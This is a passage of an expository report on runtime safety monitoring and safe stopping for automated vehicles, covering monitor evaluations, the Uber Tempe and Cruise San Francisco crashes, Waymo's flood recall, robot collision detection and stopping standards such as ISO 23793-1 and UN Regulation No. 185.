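A car travelling at 29 m/s could stop in about 75 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s², but it would need about 155 metres on a wet road where it manages only 3 m/s².

### Checking the operational design domain

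A monitor that checks general conditions can warn much earlier than one that looks for a particular obstacle. Heavy snow, for example, may start many kilometres before the bend where a truck would skid. Monitors of the operational design domain mostly compare measurements with rules that engineers have written, which makes them easier to verify than a neural network.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes three steps for automated trucks that drive between depots. The truck must classify each condition correctly, recognise when conditions fall outside the permitted range, and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The paper suggests that companies keep measuring how often the truck misses snowfall and how often the manoeuvre succeeds. The rate of missed snowfall matters most, because a truck that doesn't detect the snow won't start the manoeuvre.

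A vehicle may seem to drive normally after leaving its domain unnoticed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a system that can still drive but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If an error then occurs, whether the vehicle stops safely could be "a matter of luck". The paper also warns of rapid switching near a boundary. If the domain ends at a communication delay of 250 milliseconds, a delay that hovers around that figure could take the vehicle in and out of its domain many times a minute. Engineers can reduce this switching by using two limits, so that the vehicle leaves the domain at 250 milliseconds, for instance, and returns only below 200.

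Domain rules cover only the conditions that someone thought to list, and training data also has gaps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a trained model only approximates its domain, so it will have barely learned to handle some permitted conditions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors are therefore designed to detect inputs that differ from the training data, or signs that the model itself is failing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested both types alongside a domain monitor. A neural network was used to find the runway in 2,212 simulated images from landing aircraft, and it made an error on about 20% of them.

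The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted approach. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the image is) and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-failure monitor compared the network's internal signals with the signals it produced when it made correct detections in training.

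| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Total share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 23% | 16% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 15% | 19% |
| Model failure | 20% | 7% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 31% | 41% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, and these made up 31% of all images. In total they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the three monitors did only slightly better than chance. Only the model-failure monitor clearly beat chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is supposed to reject a forbidden approach even if the network finds the runway.

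Dario and colleagues then degraded the images. With medium defocus blur, the network failed on 42% of them, and the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every failure by rejecting every image. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of failures. The model-failure monitor caught only 6% of failures under the heaviest noise.

The team concludes that monitors like these reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. The detectors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately, so better ones that track a scene over time might do well enough. Still, these figures are a reason not to assume that a car will detect conditions it can't handle.

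### False alarms and missed hazards

Suppose a monitor estimates that a hazard is present with probability *p*. A needless stop costs *F* and a missed hazard costs *M*. Stopping then has the lower expected cost whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when the probability of a hazard reaches about 0.1%. If the company decides that needless stops are 50 times worse than it first thought, because they annoy passengers and slow trips down, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. The car would then keep driving in many situations where it used to stop, even though the hazards are just as dangerous.

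Because real hazards are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. A car that drives at 20 metres per second, checks for hazards ten times a second and meets a real one every 1,000 km makes 500,000 checks for each real hazard. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the car will brake unnecessarily about 50 times for each real hazard.

Nesti and colleagues made this kind of compromise openly. They kept the rover's side thresholds small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network can't command more than 1 metre per second. But that argument fails if something raises the speed, as the team's own simulated cyber-attack did.

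Engineers can also require an alarm to last for a set time before the machine reacts. This filters out brief false alarms, but it delays the response to every real hazard by the same amount.

A machine may continue into danger because it did not sense the hazard. It may also have sensed the hazard but given more weight to another objective, such as avoiding needless stops, or had no rule requiring it to stop. It helps to know which of these happened, because better sensing fixes only the first problem.

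### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

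| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between unknown object and vehicle | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
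| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away, which was early enough, because a car at that speed needs about 60 metres to stop with moderate braking. But whenever the software changed how it classified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It predicted either that she was stationary or that she was travelling along the next lane. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

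Once the software recognised the emergency, a rule called "action suppression" held back the brakes for one second. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

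The software could also slow the car by at most 7 m/s² and increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Reaching maximum braking therefore took 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds left. If braking within these limits couldn't prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

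After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the software brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, a car braking under the new rules from 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at about 23 mph. She might have survived that, but recognising her earlier would have helped far more. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

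For most of the 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors registered an object but its software did not recognise a hazard, which is closest to the case where a hazard is not sensed. In the last 1.2 seconds, the software recognised the hazard but gave priority first to avoiding false alarms and then to the limits on braking. Engineers wrote these priorities into the software as explicit rules, and nothing in the investigation suggests that the car learned them from a reward.

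The car also had a second, independent monitor, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented the death. Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

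The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber reported that removing the delay caused no increase in false alarms, but by then it had cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so it is unclear how many false alarms there would have been at 45 mph.

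### The flooded-lane recall

The Waymo car in San Antonio responded better than the Uber car, because it identified the water as a possible hazard and slowed down. But it still drove in, and the flood washed it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Waymo restricted its service the same day, 20 April 2026. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it with NHTSA on 6 May. Waymo estimated that all the recalled driving systems, which dated from March 2022 onwards, had the defect, so the problem lay in the software's design rather than in a faulty part on one car.

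The car sensed the hazard but didn't stop, and the filing doesn't establish why. The phrase "may slow but not stop" most suggests that the software detected the water but had no rule requiring it to stop, at least on faster roads. The software could also have weighed the water against the risk of being hit from behind, which could explain why the defect affected only those roads. Waymo explained more in a later recall over construction zones, where NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards as one possible cause.

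Waymo's interim remedy was a form of domain monitoring, and it failed in Atlanta a month later. On 20 May, streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert, one of the signals Waymo uses to restrict its service. One car needed recovery and a handful of others got stuck for a time, according to AJC's *waymo atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

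One passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, said that her car got stuck three times. It pulled over into a flooded car park, later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. If she is right about the speed, the car probably hadn't sensed the water on that road, which would make this a different failure from the one in San Antonio. Waymo said that it would improve its cars' ability to detect flash floods, but it didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. A restriction based on forecasts can't cover that case, so the car has to detect the water itself and stop.

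Waymo had not supplied a final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) told the company to describe one in an amended report. In the meantime, Waymo relied on suspending service. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* quotes Bryant Walker Smith as calling a pause "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. He added that a robotaxi service can't last if it doesn't work in bad weather.

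The pauses continued into the autumn. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). That morning, one of its cars had stopped in front of water spouting from manholes in San Francisco and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Five days later, the company paused its San Francisco service before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). Pausing service across a whole city in advance is a very low threshold for stopping. It avoids nearly all the flooded roads but also cancels many trips that would have stayed dry.

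## Recognising a collision: the Cruise crash of October 2023

No monitor prevents every collision, so a machine also has to recognise one when it happens. Roboticists usually divide this into steps. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (van Dam, Tulbure and colleagues, 2022) lists five: detection (noticing a contact), isolation (working out which part of the machine made the contact), identification (estimating the force), classification (deciding what kind of contact it was) and reaction (responding). The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco detected a collision but got the location of the impact wrong.

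### How a robot arm detects contact

Many robot arms have no touch sensors, so their software infers contact from the motors' torque, or turning force, which is roughly proportional to their current. When the arm pushes against something, the motors need more torque than the movement alone requires, and the difference is called a residual. *FACTR 2* (2026) points out that friction, play in the gears and temperature also affect the residual, so it is never exactly zero.

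Calculating the torque for free movement requires the arm's acceleration, which software has to estimate from noisy speed measurements. Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, avoid this with a standard method that tracks momentum instead:

*r* = *K* × [*P* − *P*₀ − ∫(*u* + *r*) d*t*]

Here *P* is the arm's momentum now, *P*₀ is its momentum at the start, and *u* is the rate at which the momentum should change, given the measured torques, gravity and the arm's own motion. The gain *K* sets how fast the residual *r* responds. The residual stays near zero while the arm's momentum changes as predicted, and moves towards the size of the external torque when something pushes on the arm. The software declares a collision when *r* exceeds a threshold *ε*.

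The residuals also help locate the contact, because a push on one section of the arm loads only the joints between that section and the base. If the first two joints of a three-jointed arm show a residual and the third doesn't, something has touched the second section. Finding the exact point is harder. Grinberg and Ding's two-jointed leg gives two torque readings, but a push in one plane has three unknowns (two force components and a position), so they added a force sensor at the base.

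The threshold and the gain both affect how quickly the arm responds. If a steady push of size *F* begins suddenly, *r* reaches the threshold after

*t* = −ln(1 − *ε*/*F*) / *K*

Detecting a push twice as large as the threshold takes 35 milliseconds with a gain of 20 per second and 7 milliseconds with a gain of 100. A push smaller than the threshold never triggers an alarm. Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* that raising the gain also amplifies noise and can cause false alarms. They added a cheap motion sensor to their robot, which let them calculate the external force directly. This cut detection time by up to half, and the robot detected collisions and clamping within 3 to 39 milliseconds.

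A threshold high enough to prevent false alarms can miss gentle contacts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoPRE*, had a low-cost arm push stacks of books 45 times. They set each detector's threshold as low as possible without causing false alarms during a range of ordinary movements. With those thresholds, two existing methods missed every push, while the team's own method detected 74%. Their method did better partly because it leaves the latest measurements out of its prediction of normal torque. Including those measurements can make the effects of a contact part of the prediction, which shrinks the residual.

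The signal of a collision can also disappear while the contact continues. Van Dam and colleagues filter out slow changes in force so that a four-legged robot doesn't mistake a heavy load for a collision. The filtered signal peaks when a contact starts and peaks in the opposite direction when it ends, so in between the software has to keep a record that something is still touching the robot. A car needs a similar record, because whatever it has just hit may be underneath it.

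### How the Cruise car detected contact

Most of the public evidence about the San Francisco crash comes from documents that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. They contain an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both and criticised the car's design.

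Cars can use accelerometers to detect a crash, but a person is usually too light to slow a car much. If a 1,700 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 18.6 mph and carries them along, the impact slows the car by less than 1 mph. If this takes a tenth of a second, the deceleration is about 3.3 m/s², roughly half that of hard braking. A car that relied on accelerometers alone could therefore confuse hitting a person with braking or driving over a pothole.

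Cruise's system combined several streams of data and registered a possible collision when they exceeded a threshold that varied with the data. The public version of Exponent's analysis redacts the list of sensors. After detecting a collision, the system estimated its severity, based partly on the type of object and whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. It treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, the category that includes pedestrians. To locate the impact, it checked where the car's object tracker had placed nearby objects just beforehand. The car's response to a crash therefore depended on how well it had tracked the object before hitting it.

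### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, at the junction with Market Street. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

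The table gives times relative to the moment when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
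| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath | Rises to at most 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement and traction control activates | Moving |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car | Moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and begins to stop the car | Moving |
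| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning didn't account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software identified her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car's impact. When the car braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object ahead.

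Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much the car could have done. Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the pedestrian completely, and estimated that a human driver would have taken 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react. Koopman replies that a computer could have stopped in time by responding as soon as she entered the lane. But she landed there 0.78 seconds before impact, so the software would have had no time to recognise her. Koopman argues more convincingly that the car could have slowed down earlier, because it had detected another vehicle hitting a person a few feet away and nobody could predict where she would land. Braking even half a second earlier would probably have made the impact less severe.

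### Why the car moved again

The car's lidar sensors had a poor view of the road close to its body. Just before the impact, they detected only one of the pedestrian's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracker therefore recorded her position incorrectly, and the collision system placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

For a frontal collision with a vulnerable road user, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side collision, it was programmed to respond less drastically, by pulling over and stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. Exponent treats the misidentified impact location as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept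 the car still.

Recognising the object as a person would not have changed the response, because the collision system already treated every small object as a vulnerable road user. The car therefore drove off after hitting something it was programmed to treat as possibly a person. Under its rules, the main protection for anyone underneath was the car's estimate of where the impact occurred, which could be based on a glimpse of one leg. Relying on that estimate seems a more basic flaw than the tracking error, since some tracking errors are inevitable when a person is falling or lying close to the car.

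Driving with a person underneath is far worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, so the car should stay where it is unless it is almost certain that nobody is there. Intermittent tracking in the last second before a crash seems unlikely to justify that much confidence. Koopman recommends that a car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, before it moves.

The car's left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. So although the lidar lost her in the blind area beneath the car, that doesn't fully explain why the car kept moving.

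### Why it stopped after 20 feet

The pedestrian's body prevented the wheels from turning evenly. Traction control activated 3.8 seconds after the impact, and over the next two seconds the left rear wheel's rotation diverged further from that of the other wheels. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and started to stop the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or one full block, so the car could have moved about five times as far.

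The stop condition that ended the dragging was meant for a faulty car, and the software never registered that someone was trapped. If the pedestrian had been caught in a way that let all four wheels turn normally, the car might well have continued. The stop was also slow, taking three seconds after the car registered the fault, although Exponent calls it immediate. Koopman argues that this matches the gradual stop that Cruise's documents describe for one of its fault levels.

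Remote staff had no chance to tell the car to stay where it was, because it paused for only 0.05 seconds before moving again and was already pulling over when they connected. Notes from Cruise's internal review record one operator saying you could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not verify this, because the operators it tried to reach declined an interview or didn't respond.

Remote staff need time to look at the video, understand it and answer, so a faster connection alone would not have solved the problem. Koopman therefore suggests that a car should wait for remote staff after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic. Emergency responders later used the car's communication link to ask the staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

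The company was also slow to recognise what had happened. Three minutes after the crash, the car sent a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise's response team first labelled the crash minor, and raised it to the most serious level about two hours later. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had looked at data from the remote assistance centre told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact. By then, Cruise had issued a press statement that left out the movement. The next day, it decided to keep its fleet running and didn't correct the statement.

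### Weighing the causes

The evidence that a wrong impact location led to an automatic pull-over is strong. Cruise said in a blog post that its internal analysis agreed with Exponent's, and it recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted in NHTSA (2025), the collision system could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise said that with the updated software the car would have remained stationary after the crash on 2 October. NHTSA mentions no independent test of this in its closing summary, and Cruise had ceased operations by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

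Testing such a response on real data would have been difficult in any case. Cruise gave NHTSA 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, and only five involved a collision. Five collisions are too few for a company to learn how its cars behave after hitting people, so it has to rely on simulation and staged tests with dummies.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Cruise or from firms it hired. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is so heavily redacted that it hides even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. But the central finding is that Cruise's software made a serious mistake, which the company had little reason to invent, and the timings come from the car's own logs and video. The reports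 are therefore fairly reliable on what the car did, but much less informative about why its designers chose those rules.

In particular, nothing in them shows that a reward for speed or progress made the car move. A car with such a reward might also move after a crash, because driving on would score better than stopping, so the movement alone doesn't show whether a reward caused it. But the published parts of Exponent's analysis describe fixed severity levels that determine which stopping manoeuvre the car performs. This looks like rules that engineers wrote, and the manoeuvre was meant to end the trip. Exponent does describe the system that predicted other road users' movements as a learned model. Most of its description of the planning system is blacked out, so a learned or weighted objective could still have influenced how the car carried out the pull-over.

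Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis, which had blocked San Francisco's streets in several highly publicised incidents, may have shaped Cruise's rule that its cars should pull over after a collision. This is an inference, which Koopman introduces with "One can imagine". It is plausible, because the criticism was intense and a car that pulls over blocks less traffic, but neither Koopman nor the two reports cite a document or witness that connects the criticism to the rule. Exponent reviewed Cruise's justification for where its cars may pull over, but the published version blacks out the findings. Cruise could also have chosen the rule for safety reasons, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

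## Choosing how and where a vehicle stops

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but on a motorway, staying in the lane can be more dangerous than leaving it. An automated driving system therefore needs several ways of stopping when it has to end a trip, and a sound method of choosing between them.

### Five ways to stop

Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, recalled proposing a hierarchy of stopped conditions years earlier. The table gives one possible order, from the quickest stop to the one that requires the most of the vehicle. The requirements for leaving the lane come from industry guidance, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019). The other entries are inferences from what each movement involves.

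| Option | What must still work | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | Brakes, enough grip to stay straight, a few seconds of power | Traffic behind hits the car |
| Stop gently in the lane | Brakes, steering, a view of the lane ahead, 10 to 20 seconds of power | The car travels further with its fault, then blocks the lane |
| Pull onto the shoulder | Brakes, steering, propulsion, detection of objects ahead, beside and behind | The car hits someone in the next lane or on the shoulder |
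| Leave at the next exit | All of the above for several minutes, plus recognition of signals and pedestrians | A second fault on the way, or a crash at the junction |
| Return to a depot | Everything that ordinary driving needs, perhaps at a lower speed | A whole trip with less margin for error |

Braking hard stops the car soonest but gives the driver behind the least time to respond. Suppose a car travelling at 29 metres per second (65 mph) brakes at 7 m/s² and stops in 60 metres. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 70 metres to stop. This driver starts braking at the same point on the road as the car ahead did, so needs 10 metres more than is available and hits the car. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it stops in 105 metres and the same driver stops about 35 metres behind it.

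A gentler stop requires the car to sense and steer for longer. At 2 m/s², the stop would take 14.5 seconds and cover 210 metres. A car that can no longer detect the road can't safely drive that far. If an insect swarm disables several sensors at once, for example, the consortium recommends a controlled stop in the car's path, because coasting could end in a collision.

### Comparing the expected harm

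The choice between these options can be written as a sum:

expected harm = *m* + *r* × *T*

Here *m* is the risk of the manoeuvre itself, *r* is the risk per minute at the stopping place and *T* is the number of minutes the vehicle will stand there. The system should choose the option with the lowest total risk among those it can still carry out.

Suppose a car has lost the sensors on one side and will wait 20 minutes for a recovery crew. The table gives invented figures for the chance of a serious crash, in millionths.

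| Option | *m* | *r* per minute | Total after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street: stop in the lane | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Quiet street: drive to a parking space | 10 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Motorway: stop in the lane | 20 | 50 | 1,020 |
| Motorway: pull onto the shoulder | 100 | 2 | 140 |
| Motorway: leave at the next exit | 250 | 0.1 | 252 |

On the quiet street, the car should stop in its lane. Few vehicles pass and they pass slowly, so the most dangerous part of either plan is driving to a parking space while half the car's view is missing. On the motorway, stopping in the lane is about seven times as dangerous as pulling onto the shoulder, even though the lane change needed to reach the shoulder is much riskier than anything on the quiet street.

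The answer also depends on how long the car will stand there. Going further pays off once *T* exceeds

(extra risk of the longer manoeuvre) / (reduction in risk per minute)

With these numbers, driving to the parking space becomes the better choice once the wait for a recovery crew exceeds 60 minutes, and pulling onto the motorway shoulder does so after only 100 seconds. The next exit is better than the shoulder once the wait exceeds about 79 minutes. If a company cut its recovery staff so that crews took two hours to arrive instead of 20 minutes, it would need to change where its cars stop.

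The sum doesn't reward the car for getting closer to its destination, but a designer could add a similar pressure through *r*. If the designer added 0.5 per minute for the annoyance of a blocked street, the total for stopping in the quiet lane would rise from 5 to 15, and the car would choose the parking space even though it was no safer than before. Koopman's guess about the origin of Cruise's pull-over rule describes this kind of pressure. Blocking a street can also do real harm, such as by delaying an ambulance, and that harm does belong in *r*.

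After a collision, *m* has to include the chance that someone is under the car, which can make any movement the worst option.

These sums are easy because the numbers are invented. A real system would have to estimate the risk of a lane change with damaged sensors, and the damage makes that estimate less reliable. Designers could instead work out the choices in advance for each type of road and fault, and store them in a table for the vehicle to look up. The table is easier to check, but it will have no entry for a combination that nobody foresaw.

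### The 2019 industry guidance

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium sorts stops into two categories. In "park vehicle", the car leaves the driving lane and parks. In "stop-in-path", it makes a controlled stop where it is. The consortium prefers parking after a failure that prevents the car from finishing its trip, but accepts a stop in the path when that is safer or when nothing else is possible. Its examples include:

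- a broken axle, or a steering or braking actuator that no longer carries out commands
- several redundant sensors that contradict each other
- a cyber-attack for which the car has no countermeasure
- sudden whiteout in heavy snow
- a blocked road with no usable shoulder
- a flooded road.

The consortium had therefore named stopping in the lane as a suitable response to a flood almost seven years before a Waymo car drove into one in San Antonio. The guidance was interim and non-binding, but it shows that the industry had already considered flooding.

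In another of its examples, a car loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic, which may keep it from reaching the roadside before its backup runs out. The consortium recommends that vehicles stay able to make a controlled stop the whole time they are trying to reach the roadside. For a car travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 4 m/s², that means reserving a little over 8 seconds of power for sensing, steering and braking. Once the car has stopped, something that doesn't depend on power should keep it from rolling.

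The guidance leaves open when a car should give up on parking and stop where it is, and the consortium asked standards bodies to develop criteria for this. The expected-harm sum suggests what such a criterion might look like. Suppose the motorway car reaches the shoulder with probability *p*, and otherwise comes to rest across two lanes, where the risk is 60 per minute. Its total for a 20-minute wait is then

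100 + *p* × 40 + (1 − *p*) × 1,200

When *p* is above about 24%, this is lower than the 1,020 for stopping in the lane. So on a fast road, trying to reach the shoulder can be worthwhile even if the chance of success is fairly low. The threshold would be much higher if a failed attempt were likely to cause an immediate crash.

The consortium counts a passenger's emergency stop as neither a minimal risk condition nor a failure mitigation strategy. A passenger might press the emergency stop button because of a fire in the cabin or a threat from another passenger. In a fire, the passenger needs to get out within seconds, so driving to a better stopping place could take too long.

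### ISO 23793-1

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standardized part of this in *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), which classifies minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest types, both of which end in a traffic lane. In a straight stop, the car slows down without following the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay within the lane, which matters on a bend.

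ISO describes the aim as stopping the vehicle "in the safest achievable way", not as quickly as possible, and rules out sudden hard braking as the normal method. Collision avoidance stays active during the manoeuvre, so the vehicle can still brake hard if something appears in front of it. The vehicle may also break traffic rules during the manoeuvre if that reduces the risk, for example by stopping in a lane where that is illegal.

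Once a minimal risk manoeuvre starts, the system can't return to normal driving automatically. This prevents a car from repeatedly starting and abandoning a stop when a fault comes and goes, but a false alarm also ends the trip. A car that pauses but can carry on driving within its operational design domain does not count as performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

ISO left out how a system detects a failure and how it decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry had not generally agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. The standard therefore helps only after a system has decided to stop. It does not help with a car that detects a flood and drives in at reduced speed, because that car never decides to stop.

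### A truck on a detour

The standard also covers only light-duty vehicles, although heavy trucks have fewer places to stop. A US truck can be 8.5 feet wide, which leaves at most 18 inches between it and traffic on a 10-foot shoulder.

The *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for the California DMV's proposed autonomous vehicle rules notes that after a freeway incident, police or road authorities may direct a driverless heavy truck onto another route. That route may be outside the truck's operational design domain, and trucks of that size may not normally be allowed on it. The truck may then have to move to a minimal risk condition even though nothing on it has failed.

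If the truck detects this only on the exit ramp, stopping there could block the detour for everyone behind it. Stopping on the freeway shoulder before the exit would probably do less harm, but the truck would have to identify the detour early enough, and it might have to stop while an officer was waving it on. A company could reduce the problem by including likely detours in the truck's domain before the truck starts driving the route.

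### UN Regulation No. 185

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months. It would enter into force on the date of its adoption, around the end of January 2027 at the earliest. That is a longer wait than the roughly one month that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave for the new rules. A twin regulation, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, covers countries under a separate agreement.

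Both regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its reports from vehicles in service and its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) than on pass-or-fail tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this approach in March to the forum, which the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

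The approach leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom over stopping. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is proposed guidance to accompany the regulations, the driving requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The proposal describes a vehicle fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It may be in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond a highway exit or in the nearest parking spot. These are nearly the same options as in the table of five, but the proposal doesn't rank them.

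Some systems need a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who can take over. If that person doesn't respond to a request, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, AUTOCRYPT's summary of the global regulation. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that a system that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. This is stricter than ISO's permission to break traffic rules, though the word "aim" allows for a car that can't reach such a place.

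The only braking figure in the published summaries comes from a May 2026 amendment to the global regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendment set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in table entries that specify fallback to a mitigated risk condition. At that rate, a car travelling at 65 mph stops in just over seven seconds, and the driver behind in the earlier example avoids hitting it. A parallel amendment to No. 185 added the same fallback wording to its table.

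The guidance might also supply what Smith found missing from J3016, a standard for judging which stop to expect of a system. The regulations require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver with a failing engine would normally try to reach the shoulder, so a system that stopped in the fast lane beside a clear shoulder would fall short. But GlobalAutoRegs reports that a July 2026 revision of the guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply the comparison and does not presume that any one approach is better.

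### Stops in unsafe places

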